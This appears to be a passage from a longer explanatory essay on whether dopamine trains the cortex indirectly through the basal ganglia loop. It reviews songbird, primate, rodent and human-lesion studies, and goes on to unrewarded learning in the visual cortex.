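Dopamine could affect what the cortex learns without acting there. It would train the striatum, the striatum would influence which patterns of activity occur in the cortex, and the cortex would store the patterns that occur most often. The best evidence that a brain can learn this way comes from songbirds. The evidence from mammals is more mixed, and some skills seem to move in the opposite direction, from the cortex to the structures below it.

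### Around the loop

In 1986 Garrett Alexander, Mahlon DeLong and Peter Strick proposed that the cortex and the basal ganglia form several parallel loops. Hélie, Ell and Ashby (2014), in *Learning robust cortico-cortical associations with the basal ganglia*, list five. A motor loop passes through the putamen, which is part of the striatum, and a loop for eye movements passes through the caudate nucleus, another part. Three more start in the prefrontal, orbitofrontal and anterior cingulate cortex. Each loop has the same four connections:

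1. Cells in layers III and V of the cortex excite the spiny projection neurons of the striatum. Between 5,000 and 30,000 cortical cells converge on each spiny neuron, while each cortical cell reaches only about 10 to 100 of them. Dopamine changes the strength of these synapses.
2. The spiny neurons inhibit the output cells of the basal ganglia, most of which are in the internal part of the globus pallidus. Spiny neurons are quiet most of the time.
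3. The output cells inhibit the thalamus. They fire constantly at a high rate, so they normally hold down the thalamic cells they reach.
4. The thalamus excites the cortex.

The second and third connections are both inhibitory, so they cancel out. When spiny neurons fire, they silence the output cells, which then stop inhibiting the thalamus. This process is called disinhibition. Only some spiny neurons, mainly those with D1 dopamine receptors, work this way. Those with D2 receptors act through a longer route that makes the output cells fire more. On the standard account, a burst of dopamine strengthens recently active synapses on the D1 cells and weakens those on the D2 cells, which makes the action the animal just took easier to release next time.

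It is less clear what the thalamus does once the inhibition stops. Hélie and colleagues describe two possibilities. Thalamic cells might respond to other excitatory inputs, many of which come from the cortex, so the striatum would let a cortical signal through without creating one. Or the cells might fire a burst as they rebound from inhibition, in which case the striatum could start activity in the cortex. In zebra finches, thalamic cells keep their song-related firing even after a lesion removes their input from the basal ganglia, which supports the first possibility, at least in birds.

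The number of output cells also limits how much detail the basal ganglia can specify. *Implementation of a Model of the Cortex Basal Ganglia Loop* (Arakawa, 2024) compares the roughly 100,000 neurons in the human internal globus pallidus with about 100 million cortical minicolumns, narrow columns of around 100 neurons each. That is about one output cell per thousand minicolumns. Neuroscientists disagree about whether minicolumns are meaningful units, but the mismatch is large however cortical units are counted. The basal ganglia probably can't specify a detailed pattern of cortical activity. They could still allow or suppress a pattern that arises in the cortex, which would be enough to bias what the cortex does.

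Some loops return to the cortical area they came from (closed loops), and others end in a different area (open loops). *How may the basal ganglia contribute to auditory categorization and speech perception?* (Lim, Fiez and Holt, 2014) points out that one closed loop returns to the inferior temporal cortex, which recognises objects by sight. Reward could therefore influence some sensory areas through the striatum. But Hélie and colleagues exclude one area, the primary visual cortex, from the cortical input to the basal ganglia, and this area also has few dopamine fibres in rodents. Any influence of reward there would probably have to come through other cortical areas or a messenger other than dopamine.

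### Storing what the striatum selects

Ashby, Ennis and Spiering (2007), in *A neurobiological theory of automaticity in perceptual categorization*, used this anatomy to model how people learn to sort pictures into categories until they can do it without thinking. In the model, two routes connect the sensory areas to the premotor cortex, which selects the response. The longer route, through the striatum, globus pallidus and thalamus, learns quickly because dopamine signals which responses were right. The shorter route runs directly from the sensory areas to the premotor cortex. It learns slowly by a Hebbian rule, which strengthens a synapse when the sending and receiving cells are active together, regardless of reward. At first the longer route determines most responses, but with practice the shorter one takes over.

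The cortex could acquire a rewarded habit in this way. For example, suppose an animal gets food for turning left after a tone. At first it guesses, turning left on 50% of trials, but dopamine then trains the striatum until the animal turns left on 90%. Meanwhile, a cortical link between the tone and each turn grows by 0.01 every time the two occur together, whether or not food follows. Over the next 100 trials, the link to the left turn grows by 0.9 and the link to the right turn by 0.1. If the animal had kept guessing, both would have grown by 0.5, so reward has changed the cortex only by changing how often each pairing occurs.

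The habit would survive if the animal then lost the input from its striatum. The animal would turn left every time if the cortex always followed the stronger link, and on about 90% of trials if the cortex chose in proportion to the strength of the links.

But if the experimenter then starts to reward right turns, the animal continues to turn left. It gets no reward, yet each left turn strengthens the old link further. A cortex that received its own signed error signal would gradually weaken that link. So under the model, an animal without its striatum should keep its old habits and be unable to change them. If dopamine teaches the cortex directly, the animal should be able to relearn, though perhaps slowly.

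Topalidou, Kase and colleagues (2015), in *The formation of habits in the neocortex*, showed that the idea works in a simulation. Their model chose between two options that paid off at different rates, and its cortical connections changed after every choice, rewarded or not. By the time they switched off the output of the simulated basal ganglia, the learning had transferred to the cortex. *The onset of motor learning impairments in Parkinson's disease* (2024) applies the same scheme to Parkinson's, in which people lose dopamine neurons.

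A cortex that learns from whatever the animal does can also learn bad habits. In Arakawa's simulation, the cortex proposes actions, the basal ganglia learn from reward which ones to allow, and the cortex learns to predict the allowed actions. Arakawa warns that the cortex could get stuck on a poor choice, because proposing it more often gives the cortex more practice at it. He suggests either making some choices at random or using reward in the cortex's own learning, and notes that dopamine fibres in the cortex make the second biologically plausible.

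Hélie and colleagues leave reward out of the cortical rule for a different reason. They argue that cortical dopamine changes too slowly to mark the right synapses, citing an experiment in which a single food pellet raised dopamine in a rat's prefrontal cortex for about 30 minutes. This argument is weaker than it was in 2014, because newer sensors show dopamine in the cortex rising and falling within seconds around individual rewards. The food-pellet experiment sampled fluid from the brain, a method that can't follow such rapid changes.

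### How songbirds learn to sing

Young male zebra finches memorise an adult's song and then practise until their own song resembles it. Two forebrain pathways take part. The motor pathway produces the song through an area called RA. The other pathway is a loop through Area X (part of the basal ganglia), the thalamus and an area called LMAN, which also sends fibres to RA. RA and LMAN are roughly equivalent to parts of the mammalian cortex, though they have no layers. Researchers can conveniently test the model by silencing the loop at LMAN and observing what the motor pathway does alone.

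Ölveczky, Andalman and Fee (2005), in *Vocal Experimentation in the Juvenile Songbird Requires a Basal Ganglia Circuit*, did this in young finches. The birds' songs, which normally vary a lot from one attempt to the next, quickly became much more uniform. The loop therefore seems to supply the variation needed for learning by trial and error.

Dopamine in Area X appears to track the quality of each attempt. *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement* (Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues, 2025) reports recordings from six young finches, made from day 61 to day 100 after hatching, as they practised a total of 25 syllables. The researchers measured how close each attempt was to the syllable's eventual adult form and compared this with the previous 11 attempts. Dopamine rose after the best tenth of attempts for 24 of the 25 syllables, about 270 milliseconds after the syllable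 began, and fell after the worst tenth for all 25. Attempts in between produced graded responses. The birds received no food or other reward for singing well, so they must have been working towards an internal standard.

Dopamine also predicted how the song would change later the same day. The group found which change in sound went with higher dopamine in blocks of 150 attempts, and later attempts had, on average, shifted in that direction. This is a correlation, but earlier experiments had shown cause and effect in adults. When researchers used light to activate dopamine fibres in Area X after high-pitched versions of a syllable, the birds began to sing that syllable at a higher pitch.

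The remaining question is whether the motor pathway acquires what the loop learns. Andalman and Fee (2009), in *A basal ganglia-forebrain circuit in the songbird biases motor output*, trained adult finches to change the pitch of a syllable by playing unpleasant noise whenever the pitch was on the wrong side of a threshold. Silencing LMAN undid part of the recent change, so the loop had been pushing the pitch in the direction that avoided the noise. Within one day, the motor pathway could produce the change without LMAN. Andalman and Fee conclude that the loop first corrects the behaviour and then trains the cortex-like area to produce it. Warren, Tumer and colleagues (2011), in *Mechanisms and time course of vocal learning and consolidation*, later maintained a learned pitch in adult birds and silenced LMAN at intervals. They found that the transfer took several days, and their results suggest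 that it happens gradually as the birds sing.

The loop's influence is also precise in time. *Dynamic top-down biasing implements rapid adaptive changes to individual movements* (2023) reports that disrupting LMAN with a weak current just before a syllable removed that syllable's learned bias. A general change in arousal would not explain this, because its effect would not depend on such a narrow window.

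In *Covert skill learning in a cortical-basal ganglia circuit*, Charlesworth, Warren and Brainard (2012) blocked LMAN's influence on RA while the birds were training. The birds' pitch hardly changed, but when the block ended it shifted almost at once in the direction that avoided the noise. The loop had learned from the outcomes even though it had not been controlling the song. It is unclear from this experiment whether RA can learn from outcomes by itself. RA received whatever dopamine normally reaches it and learned nothing, but the drug blocked a type of glutamate receptor that many synapses need in order to strengthen, so RA may not have been able to learn from any signal.

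These experiments support every step of the model: an error signal in the basal ganglia, a bias on behaviour, and a later change elsewhere that persists without the bias. None of them measured the synapses in RA during the transfer, so they don't show that the later change follows a Hebbian rule. Birdsong is also unusually specialised, with a loop almost dedicated to it.

### Does the striatum learn first in monkeys and people?

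If the striatum trains the cortex, striatal activity should change before cortical activity during learning. In 2005 Anitha Pasupathy and Earl Miller recorded from both areas in monkeys that had learned to look left after one picture and right after another. They then repeatedly swapped the correct responses without warning. After each swap, neurons in the caudate nucleus, part of the striatum, changed abruptly to signal the new direction, while neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex changed more gradually.

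The order fits the model, but the monkeys' choices improved gradually, at a rate closer to that of the prefrontal neurons than the striatal ones. In the model, the striatum controls behaviour early in learning, so the choices should have improved as abruptly as the striatal activity changed. Perhaps the striatum's influence takes time to overcome an old habit in the cortex. Or both areas may have been learning from a common source at different rates, with neither training the other.

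The striatum doesn't always change before the cortex, either. In 2004 Peter Brasted and Steven Wise found that neurons in the premotor cortex and the putamen changed at about the same rate while monkeys learned which movement went with which picture. One might expect this in a closed loop, where a change in any part soon affects the others. In 2011 Evan Antzoulatos and Miller found that when monkeys learned categories, the striatum was more closely involved in linking individual pictures to responses, and the prefrontal cortex in learning the general category. That wouldn't happen if the striatum had to teach the cortex the category first.

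The other half of the prediction is that the striatum should matter less after long practice. Hélie and colleagues describe a study in which people practised a difficult categorisation task for more than 10,000 trials. Early on, striatal activity predicted their performance, but later only cortical activity did. In the fourth session of a study in which rats learned to press a lever at a tone, some striatal neurons fired just before the press. In the fifth and sixth sessions they fired after it, too late to cause it, and eventually they stopped responding. Drugs that block D1 receptors disrupted a similar habit early in training but not after much more practice.

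Switching off the output of the basal ganglia is a more direct test. In 2010 Michel Desmurget and Robert Turner trained two monkeys extensively on a sequence of arm movements, then silenced the motor part of the internal globus pallidus with an injection. The monkeys moved more slowly and less accurately, but they could still perform the sequence. According to the model, the same injection early in training would have prevented them from learning it, but Hélie and colleagues noted that nobody had tried this.

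Camille Piron and colleagues later did a similar experiment using cues and choices instead of movement sequences. *Reward Based Motor Adaptation Mediated by Basal Ganglia* reports that when the researchers silenced the output cells with an injection, monkeys still made well-learned choices but could not learn new ones. This is some of the stronger evidence that the loop is necessary, because the monkeys could still get rewards and their dopamine fibres to the cortex were still in place, yet the cortex didn't learn the new choices on its own.

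For two reasons, the result may be weak evidence against direct teaching. The globus pallidus also influences the dopamine neurons, partly through the lateral habenula, so silencing the globus pallidus may have distorted the error signal itself. And if dopamine teaches the cortex slowly, one session might be too short to see any learning.

### Mice with dopamine only in the striatum

Researchers can use genetics to remove dopamine from nearly the whole brain and restore it in one place. Richard Palmiter's laboratory bred mice whose dopamine neurons can't make dopamine because they lack the enzyme TH. Without daily levodopa, the mice barely move or eat, and they starve. In 2006 Thomas Hnasko and colleagues injected these mice with a virus that enters the ends of fibres in the upper striatum, travels back to the midbrain and switches the TH gene on again. The mice then moved and ate well enough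 to live without levodopa.

Using the same approach, Martin Darvas and Palmiter reported in 2009 that mice with dopamine restored only to the upper outer striatum could learn several tasks that involved telling cues or places apart. Many kinds of learning therefore don't need a normal dopamine supply in the cortex.

Avoidance learning needed dopamine in more of the brain. In a 2011 study by Darvas, Jonathan Fadok and Palmiter, mice had to move to the other side of a box when they heard a sound to avoid a shock. They learned this only when the researchers restored dopamine to both the whole striatum and the amygdala. Restoring it to either of these alone, or to the prefrontal cortex alone, was not enough. Once the mice had practised extensively with levodopa, dopamine in the striatum alone was enough to maintain the habit.

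We can infer little from the failure of the mice with dopamine only in the prefrontal cortex, since a mouse without striatal dopamine hardly moves. The success of the mice without restored cortical dopamine is more informative, and it fits the finding that silencing dopamine fibres in the medial prefrontal cortex slows avoidance learning without preventing it.

But the cortex of these mice probably still contained some dopamine. The mice are bred to keep a working TH gene in their noradrenaline neurons, which may release some dopamine in the cortex. Some of the rescued midbrain neurons could also have branches that reach the cortex. A bigger limitation is that the researchers measured behaviour and not changes in the cortex. The mice may have learned with their striatum alone. If so, the experiments show that mice can learn without cortical dopamine, but not that the loop trained the cortex.

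### People who stop starting things

Damage to the basal ganglia in people shows how much the cortex relies on the loop, even after a lifetime of learning. In the 1980s the French neurologist Dominique Laplane and his colleagues described patients with damage on both sides of the brain, often centred on the globus pallidus. Left alone, they could sit for hours doing nothing, and some said their minds were empty during this time. When asked a question or given a task, they could respond normally, and some did well on intelligence tests. Laplane called the condition a loss of psychic self-activation.

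Loss of initiative is not a common result of damage to the basal ganglia. In 1994 Kailash Bhatia and David Marsden reviewed 240 published cases and found it in 13% of them, and in 28% of those with damage to the caudate nucleus, which is part of the loops with the prefrontal cortex. These cases may not be representative, since doctors are more likely to publish unusual ones.

Liane Schmidt and colleagues tested 13 patients with the condition in 2008. The patients squeezed a handgrip to win varying amounts of money, either as hard as the researchers told them to or as hard as they liked. They adjusted their force to the instructions about as well as people with Parkinson's disease did but, unlike them, didn't squeeze harder for more money. Yet their skin conductance, a measure of emotional arousal, changed normally with the amount at stake, so they did register what the money was worth.

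The bias-then-store model predicts roughly this pattern for a person who loses the bias. The skills remain in the cortex and a strong external prompt can trigger them, but the expected value of an outcome can no longer determine which one the person uses. The patients' symptoms also suggest that the loop selects thoughts as well as movements, which matters for whether drives shape thinking.

However, these cases are only indirect evidence about learning. The patients had trouble using what they already knew, and damage that impairs selection need not impair storage. They presumably still had dopamine fibres in the cortex, which did not compensate for the damage. But this is evidence about starting an action, not about changing synapses, and nobody claims that cortical dopamine can replace the basal ganglia in starting actions. Some causes of the damage, such as carbon monoxide poisoning,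 can also harm other parts of the brain.

### When the cortex is the tutor

In some experiments the cortex is necessary for learning a skill but not for performing it, the opposite of what the model predicts. In 2015 Risa Kawai and colleagues at Harvard trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, to get water. Over weeks of practice, each rat developed its own precise routine for filling the gap. The researchers then removed the motor cortex on both sides. After recovering from surgery, the rats performed their routines much as before. Rats that lost their motor cortex before training never mastered the timing.

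Kawai and colleagues suggested that the motor cortex trains the circuits below it. A 2022 study from the same laboratory, by Steffen Wolff and colleagues, supports this. It reported that silencing the motor cortex's input to the striatum prevented rats from learning the task but did not disrupt a routine they had already learned. Silencing the thalamus's input to the striatum disrupted both learning and the learned routine.

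Murray and Escola (2020), in *Remembrance of things practiced with fast and slow learning*, modelled this kind of transfer. Their model also has a fast learner and a slow one, but the cortical pathway learns fast and the subcortical pathway learns slowly. As the animal repeats a behaviour, control passes from the cortex to the subcortical circuits, where later learning is less likely to overwrite the behaviour.

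Other evidence places well-practised skills in the striatum. Monkeys performed familiar sequences badly when researchers silenced their posterior putamen, but they could still learn new ones. Silencing a more anterior part of the striatum had roughly the opposite effect. *Reopening Motor Learning Windows*, a 2026 review, takes such results as evidence that skills move from the cortex and the anterior striatum towards the posterior striatum as they become automatic. Hélie and colleagues reply that the monkeys may not have practised for long enough, and that skills might pass through the posterior striatum on their way to the cortex. That would fit Desmurget and Turner's result, but it doesn't explain why Kawai's rats didn't need a motor cortex after weeks of practice.

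Whether a practised movement needs the motor cortex probably depends on the task. Filling a gap of 700 milliseconds doesn't require fine control of the fingers, and older circuits in the brainstem and spinal cord may be able to manage it. But when Adam Hantman's group briefly silenced the motor cortex of practised mice with light in 2015, the mice could not start reaching for food, and those already reaching stopped. The evidence for dopamine's role in M1 comes mainly from reaching tasks, so Kawai's result is less of a problem for it than it might seem.

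The thalamus's own connections in M1 raise another difficulty for the model. In *Presynaptic supervision of cortical spine dynamics in motor learning*, Sohn, Suzuki and colleagues (2022) trained mice to reach for seeds, photographed new spines on layer 5 cells, and used stains to identify which spines had input from the cortex and which from the thalamus. After four days of practice, 65% of the new spines had cortical input. By day 8, an estimated 82% of these had disappeared, compared with 9% of the new spines with thalamic input.

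The group also silenced the cells that supply these inputs. Mice learned more slowly when cells in the secondary motor cortex that project to M1 were silenced. Silencing the thalamic cells that project to M1 made no significant difference to learning. In mice that had already learned the skill, silencing the thalamic input reduced their success, but silencing the cortical input didn't.

In the bias-then-store model, the route through the thalamus should matter early and the cortical route late. Sohn and colleagues found the opposite for these inputs to M1. Their method may have missed an early role for the thalamus, because the virus they used reached only about 36% of the cells at the injection sites. Mice with a silenced thalamus also kept more of their new cortical spines, which may have compensated for the silencing. And these parts of the thalamus receive signals from the cerebellum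 as well as the basal ganglia, so the long-lasting spines may not have carried any signals from the striatum. The simple version of the model doesn't fit these data, but a modified version could, in which the loop biases the secondary motor cortex, which then guides M1.

### Instead of direct teaching, or beside it?

The loop makes direct teaching by dopamine less necessary. If the striatum can make the right patterns occur more often, the cortex can acquire rewarded habits without a reward signal of its own. But the loop doesn't rule out a direct role for dopamine, and it can't easily explain all the results of local experiments in the cortex.

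Removing dopamine from M1 impairs learning of a reaching task even when the striatum has its normal supply, and blocking D2 receptors in the upper striatum had no detectable effect on the same task. The two routes together could explain the M1 result if the loop influences which cells are active together and dopamine in the cortex sets how much their connections change.

In the earlier example, the cortical links grew by 0.01 per pairing. Suppose a loss of cortical dopamine cuts this to a fifth. Over 100 trials at 90% correct, the link to the left turn grows by 0.18 and the link to the right turn by 0.02. The ratio is still nine to one, but the difference is 0.16 instead of 0.8, so the cortex needs five times as many trials to build the same habit. Dopamine here is purely permissive. Now suppose cortical dopamine is intact and reward briefly raises it, doubling the change on rewarded trials.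 The links then grow by 1.8 and 0.1, a ratio of eighteen to one. Even an unsigned dopamine signal in the cortex, which recordings in rodents suggest, could therefore strengthen the cortex's bias toward the action the loop has selected.

Song learning may combine the two routes in a similar way. Young finches copy a live tutor's song but not one played through a loudspeaker. In 2018 Masashi Tanaka and colleagues found that a singing tutor excites midbrain neurons that release dopamine in HVC, a cortex-like area that drives RA. Blocking dopamine signalling there during tutoring prevented the young birds from copying the song. When the researchers stimulated these neurons' fibres in HVC while a loudspeaker played a song, the birds copied it. So dopamine in a cortex-like area seems to help the bird memorize the tutor's song, and dopamine in the basal ganglia then helps it match that song through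 practice. The signal in HVC appears to mark a song as worth learning, which is closer to permitting learning than to grading each attempt.

The experiments in which rats heard tones before or after midbrain stimulation are harder to explain through the loop. In the model, reward affects the cortex by changing how often a pattern occurs, but here the experimenters controlled how often each tone played, and the rats had no choices to make. The loop could still have contributed if the striatum learned to amplify the auditory cortex's response to one tone and suppress its response to the other. Lim and colleagues describe a model in which dopamine in the striatum has a similar effect on visual areas, through the loop that returns to the inferior temporal cortex. They also review studies in which people learned to categorise unfamiliar sounds by playing a video game. The game engaged the posterior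 striatum and changed the brain's response within 100 milliseconds of a sound. Such an early change suggests that sensory processing changed, but brain scans can't show which route produced it.

An experiment could separate the routes by stimulating dopamine fibres in the cortex while silencing the output of the basal ganglia. If a burst of dopamine in M1 after a pairing still strengthened the synapse, and a pause still weakened it, the loop would not be needed for those changes. If the effect disappeared, researchers would have to check that the cortical cells were still firing normally before concluding that the loop was necessary, because silencing the basal ganglia would remove their inhibition of the thalamus and so alter cortical activity.

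## How much does the cortex learn without reward?

The cortex also learns without reward. In the visual cortex of mice and monkeys, merely seeing things changes neurons in many of the same ways as rewarded training. That leaves less for a reward signal to explain there, but it doesn't show which learning rule the cortex uses or whether dopamine plays some other part.

### Learning by predicting the input

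A network can learn without rewards or labels by predicting its own input. It might predict the next image from the current one, or a hidden part of an image from the rest, and then change its connections to make the error smaller. Machine-learning researchers call this self-supervised learning, because the input itself supplies the right answer. A simple measure of the error, called the loss, is the squared difference between the actual input x and the predicted input x̂:

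loss = (x − x̂)²

Suppose the prediction is a weighted sum of the activity of other cells, where aᵢ is the activity of cell i and wᵢ is the strength of its connection. The loss falls fastest if each connection changes as follows:

change in wᵢ = rate × (x − x̂) × aᵢ

In one example, picture B always follows picture A. One cell is active during A (a = 1), and another should be active during B (x = 1). The connection between them starts at 0, and the learning rate is 0.1. The rule has the same form as in the juice example, with an input in place of a reward, so the connection grows just as V(tone) did, reaching 0.65 after ten repetitions. The loss falls from 1 to about 0.12.

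The two rules use different amounts of feedback. The reward prediction error δ is one number for the whole animal, but a network that predicts the activity of 1,000 cells has 1,000 errors, one for each cell. The change in each connection depends only on the activity of its sending cell and the error at its receiving cell. This makes credit assignment easy in a network with one layer of connections, but it is hard in a network with several.

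In 1999 Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard proposed a model of the visual cortex called predictive coding. Each visual area sends the area below it a prediction of that area's activity, and the lower area sends back only the difference between the prediction and its actual activity. Cells in the cortex would then signal the error by firing, without needing a messenger from the midbrain to deliver it.

Unsupervised learning covers all learning without rewards or labels, and much of it involves no prediction. A Hebbian rule, for example, keeps strengthening the connection between A and B even after B is completely predictable. Other methods compress the input by keeping the patterns that vary most. Doya's division of labour, which assigns unsupervised learning to the cortex, is compatible with any of these.

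### Mice that ran for no reward

*Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks* (Zhong, Baptista and colleagues, 2025) compared rewarded and unrewarded learning in the mouse visual cortex. Mice ran on a ball through virtual corridors whose walls showed pieces of large photographs, such as leaves in one corridor and circles in the other. Thirsty mice in the task group could get water in one corridor after a sound. Mice in the unrewarded group ran through the same corridors for about as long, but got no water and weren't thirsty. A control group ran through corridors with plain stripes, called gratings. The researchers made 89 recordings from 19 mice, before and after about two weeks of training or exposure, each capturing between 20,547 and 89,577 neurons at a time.

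A neuron counted as selective if its average responses in the two corridors differed, in either direction, by at least 0.3 times the average of its two standard deviations. The clearest change was in a group of medial areas, towards the midline of the brain. The share of selective neurons there rose in four task mice (p = 0.007) and nine unrewarded mice (p = 0.0003), but not significantly in three mice that had seen gratings (p = 0.32). The p-values imply that the average rise was about 3.3 times its standard deviation across mice in the task group and 2.0 times in the unrewarded group. Both are very large effects, though an estimate from four mice is rough.

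The groups didn't match in every area. Zhong and colleagues write that the lateral areas didn't change and that the anterior areas changed only in the task group. Yet their statistics show significant changes in the lateral areas of task mice (p = 0.03) and the anterior areas of unrewarded mice (p = 0.02). They didn't correct for testing several regions, so either result could be due to chance. They also compared each group with its own starting point instead of with the other groups, and with so few mice they could have missed a moderate effect of reward.

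A later stage of the experiment gives stronger evidence of learning without reward. The researchers introduced a second piece of the leaf photograph, which never brought water. The task mice licked at first and then learned to stop. In both the task mice and the unrewarded mice, more neurons in the medial areas responded differently to the two leaf patterns than in mice that had seen neither (p < 0.0001 for each group). The unrewarded mice got no water with either pattern, so a difference in reward can't explain why their neurons responded differently to the two.

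Reward did have an effect in the anterior visual areas. Some neurons there became active in the rewarded corridor several seconds before the first lick, and fell quiet when the water arrived. When the second leaf pattern was new, they were also more active on trials when the mouse licked than when it didn't. The number of such neurons grew in the task mice (p = 0.007) but not in the unrewarded ones (p = 0.71). Their activity resembles the expectation V(now) more than the error δ, which should be positive when water comes unexpectedly. This activity shows that these areas have information about upcoming rewards, but not how they got it or whether their synapses learn from it.

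Zhong's group then tested whether exposure helps mice learn a task later. Eleven mice spent ten days running through corridors with natural textures, seven ran through corridors with gratings, and five did neither. All then trained for five days with water in one corridor. On the second day, the first on which they had to lick for the water, the texture group told the corridors apart better than the mice without exposure (p = 0.006) and the grating group (p = 0.03). These p-values correspond to differences of about 1.8 and 1.1 standard deviations. By the fifth day, all three groups did well.

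The comparison with the grating group matters most because it isolates the effect of seeing those particular pictures. The difference was significant on only one of the five days and wouldn't remain significant after correcting for testing all five. On the first day, the grating group also did better than the mice without exposure (p = 0.008), so some of the benefit came from getting used to virtual corridors. The pictures themselves plausibly gave the mice a head start, but that result needs replicating.

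It would also fit a result from 1930. Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik let rats explore a maze for ten days without food at the end. Once food appeared there, these rats quickly made as few errors as rats that had found food from the beginning.

Zhong concludes that most learning is unsupervised (*Distinct streams for supervised and unsupervised learning in the visual cortex*, an online summary of the work). This may be true of learning to distinguish pictures. But the thirsty mice in this task also needed to learn which corridor had water, and they couldn't learn that from the pictures alone.

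### Changing what monkeys have learned to see

Experiments on monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the visual pathway that recognises objects, show more precisely how exposure can change a neuron. A neuron there that responds more to one object than to another usually does so wherever the objects appear and whatever their size. Nuo Li and James DiCarlo suspected that the cortex learns this tolerance from timing, since images that follow each other within a fraction of a second usually show the same object. In 2008 they reported that after they repeatedly swapped two objects at one position, monkeys' neurons became worse at distinguishing the objects there.

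Li and DiCarlo (2010) did the same with size in *Unsupervised Natural Visual Experience Rapidly Reshapes Size-Invariant Object Representation*. A tenth of a second after a monkey looked at an object, the image grew or shrank. At one size it also turned into a different object, while at another it remained the same object. The researchers measured responses at 27 sites in two monkeys. For every 800 swaps, the preference for one object over the other fell by an average of 9.2 spikes per second at the swapped size. It didn't change significantly at the other size, or for a pair of objects that the monkeys hadn't seen during the exposure. The change built up over two to three hours.

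However, *Mechanisms of object recognition*, a review that compares pigeons with primates, points out that the monkeys were rewarded for looking at the objects. Reward can't easily explain the direction of the change, because swapped and ordinary exposures came in random order and only the swapped ones caused confusion. But some reward might have been necessary for the neurons to change at all.

Li and DiCarlo (2012), in *Neuronal Learning of Invariant Object Representation in the Ventral Visual Stream*, argue that this learning doesn't depend on reward. According to the review, they found that it didn't vary with the size or timing of the reward, but this doesn't show that it would happen without any reward. The review also cites an experiment in which simple exposure was not enough and the animals had to learn to discriminate the objects for reward. The evidence against reward as the teacher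 in Li and DiCarlo's task is therefore stronger than the evidence against a permissive role.

Such changes may also affect behaviour. Jia, Hong and DiCarlo (2021), in *Unsupervised changes in core object recognition behavior are predicted by neural plasticity*, used a model of plasticity in these neurons to predict how unsupervised visual experience would change people's recognition of objects.

Earlier recordings also suggest that the inferior temporal cortex learns the appearance of things more than their reward value. In *Hippocampal Discoveries*, Edmund Rolls describes neurons there that kept responding to visual stimuli after monkeys had eaten their fill. The neurons' responses didn't reverse when experimenters switched which stimulus was rewarded.

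### Does the cortex learn by prediction?

In 2014 Jeffrey Gavornik and Mark Bear showed mice the same sequence of four gratings over several days, with no reward. According to *Where's the Noise?*, a modelling study, the primary visual cortex (V1) came to respond more strongly to the trained order, ABCD, than to the reverse, DCBA. Both sequences contain the same gratings, so the cortex must have been sensitive to their order. When Gavornik and Bear left out a grating, V1 also responded around the time when it should have appeared. In monkeys, activity in a visual area called V4 also reflects the order of images that the animals have passively watched, according to *Sequential experience reshapes population representations in visual cortex*.

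Predictive coding implies that the cortex responds both when an expected picture is missing and when the wrong picture appears, so a response to a missing picture supports the theory but isn't enough on its own. Knudstrup, Martinez and Gavornik (2024), in *Learned response dynamics reflect stimulus timing and encode temporal expectation violations*, tested both cases by recording individual neurons in the upper layers of V1. Activity rose when an expected grating failed to appear, but an unexpected substitute produced no significant error response.

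By contrast, Homann, Berry and colleagues (2018), in the conference abstract *Predictive computations in the primary visual cortex*, did see responses to wrong pictures. They showed mice a repeating sequence of images, and about 98% of the V1 neurons they recorded became much less active within a few repeats. An image that broke the sequence made these neurons fire again briefly. The burst could be a prediction error, but fatigue might also explain it, because cells that respond to the repeated images would have tired, while those that respond to the new image would not.

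Neurons can also learn to anticipate without calculating an error. In *Bridging structure and function* (Klos, Miner and Triesch, 2018), a simulated V1 learned sequences with two simpler mechanisms. One strengthened a connection when the sending cell fired just before the receiving cell, and the other kept each cell's overall activity within a normal range. The network learned to complete familiar sequences because each pattern had formed connections to the next. *The combination of Hebbian and predictive plasticity learns invariant object representations* takes an intermediate approach, using a learning rule with a Hebbian part and a predictive part. A network trained with this rule reproduced the main changes that Li and DiCarlo saw in monkeys.

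V1 may not learn sequences by itself, either. *Efficient Temporal Coding in the Early Visual System* notes that later work found the effect Gavornik and Bear discovered requires an intact hippocampus, a structure important for memory. The hippocampus might make the prediction, and V1 might only reflect it.

### Comparing artificial networks with the visual cortex

Another approach is to train artificial networks by different methods and see which method produces the network most like the brain. Researchers show the same images to a network and an animal, find the combination of the network's units that best predicts each neuron's response, and test those predictions on new images.

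*Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system* compared several neural networks with the mouse visual cortex and found that the best match was trained by contrastive learning. In this method, a network learns to represent two altered versions of one image similarly and different images differently. The method is self-supervised because the training signal comes from the images themselves, but the network doesn't predict what comes next. How well a network named objects was unrelated to how well it matched the mouse cortex, although the two are correlated in primates. In 2021 Chengxu Zhuang and colleagues found that contrastive networks also matched the primate visual cortex about as well as networks trained with human labels.

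More recently, Passi, Robinson and Bonner (2026), in *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy*, built a network in which each layer just compresses its input, keeping the patterns that vary most across natural images, without using prediction or contrast. After training on only 1,000 images, it predicted brain scans from eight people much better than an untrained copy did. Further training with labels improved the match in the later layers. With 1,000 images, this combination matched the scans better than training with labels alone, but with 10,000 images the two were about equal.

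In another test, a network's units determined groups of images, and people judged which of two groups resembled a third. They agreed with the compressing network 87% of the time, compared with 68% for an untrained network and 96% for one trained with labels on the full set of about a million images.

Learning methods with quite different objectives can therefore produce networks that resemble the visual cortex. The comparisons support the idea that much of its structure comes from the statistics of images, but they are weak evidence that the cortex learns by prediction in particular.

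### When reward changes the visual cortex

Exposure can't explain everything the cortex learns. In 2006 Marshall Shuler and Mark Bear gave rats goggles that could flash light into either eye. A flash in one eye meant that water would come after a few licks, and a flash in the other meant it would take more. After training, the activity of many V1 neurons reflected when the rat could expect the water. The flashes themselves contained no information about this delay, so the neurons' responses must have depended on the reward. But later work linked the effect to acetylcholine, not dopamine.

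In 2015 Jasper Poort and colleagues followed the same V1 neurons while mice learned which of two patterns brought a reward. The patterns produced increasingly distinct activity as the mice improved. Zhong's group argues that such changes might have happened without the task, since they resemble those it saw in unrewarded mice. But Poort and colleagues also found signals that mere exposure would not easily produce. Some depended on whether the mouse was engaged in the task, and others reflected its anticipation or choice.

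*Reward Association Enhances Stimulus-Specific Representations in Primary Visual Cortex* (Henschke, Dylda and colleagues, 2020) separated the effect of reward from that of exposure. Three groups of nine mice saw a grating at one angle for 15 minutes a day over five days. The share of V1 neurons selective for that angle rose in mice that earned water by licking in part of a virtual corridor. It didn't change significantly in mice that ran through the corridor without water, and it fell in mice that watched the grating on a single screen without water. A computer program that identified the grating from the neurons' activity became 10 percentage points more accurate, on average, in the rewarded mice.

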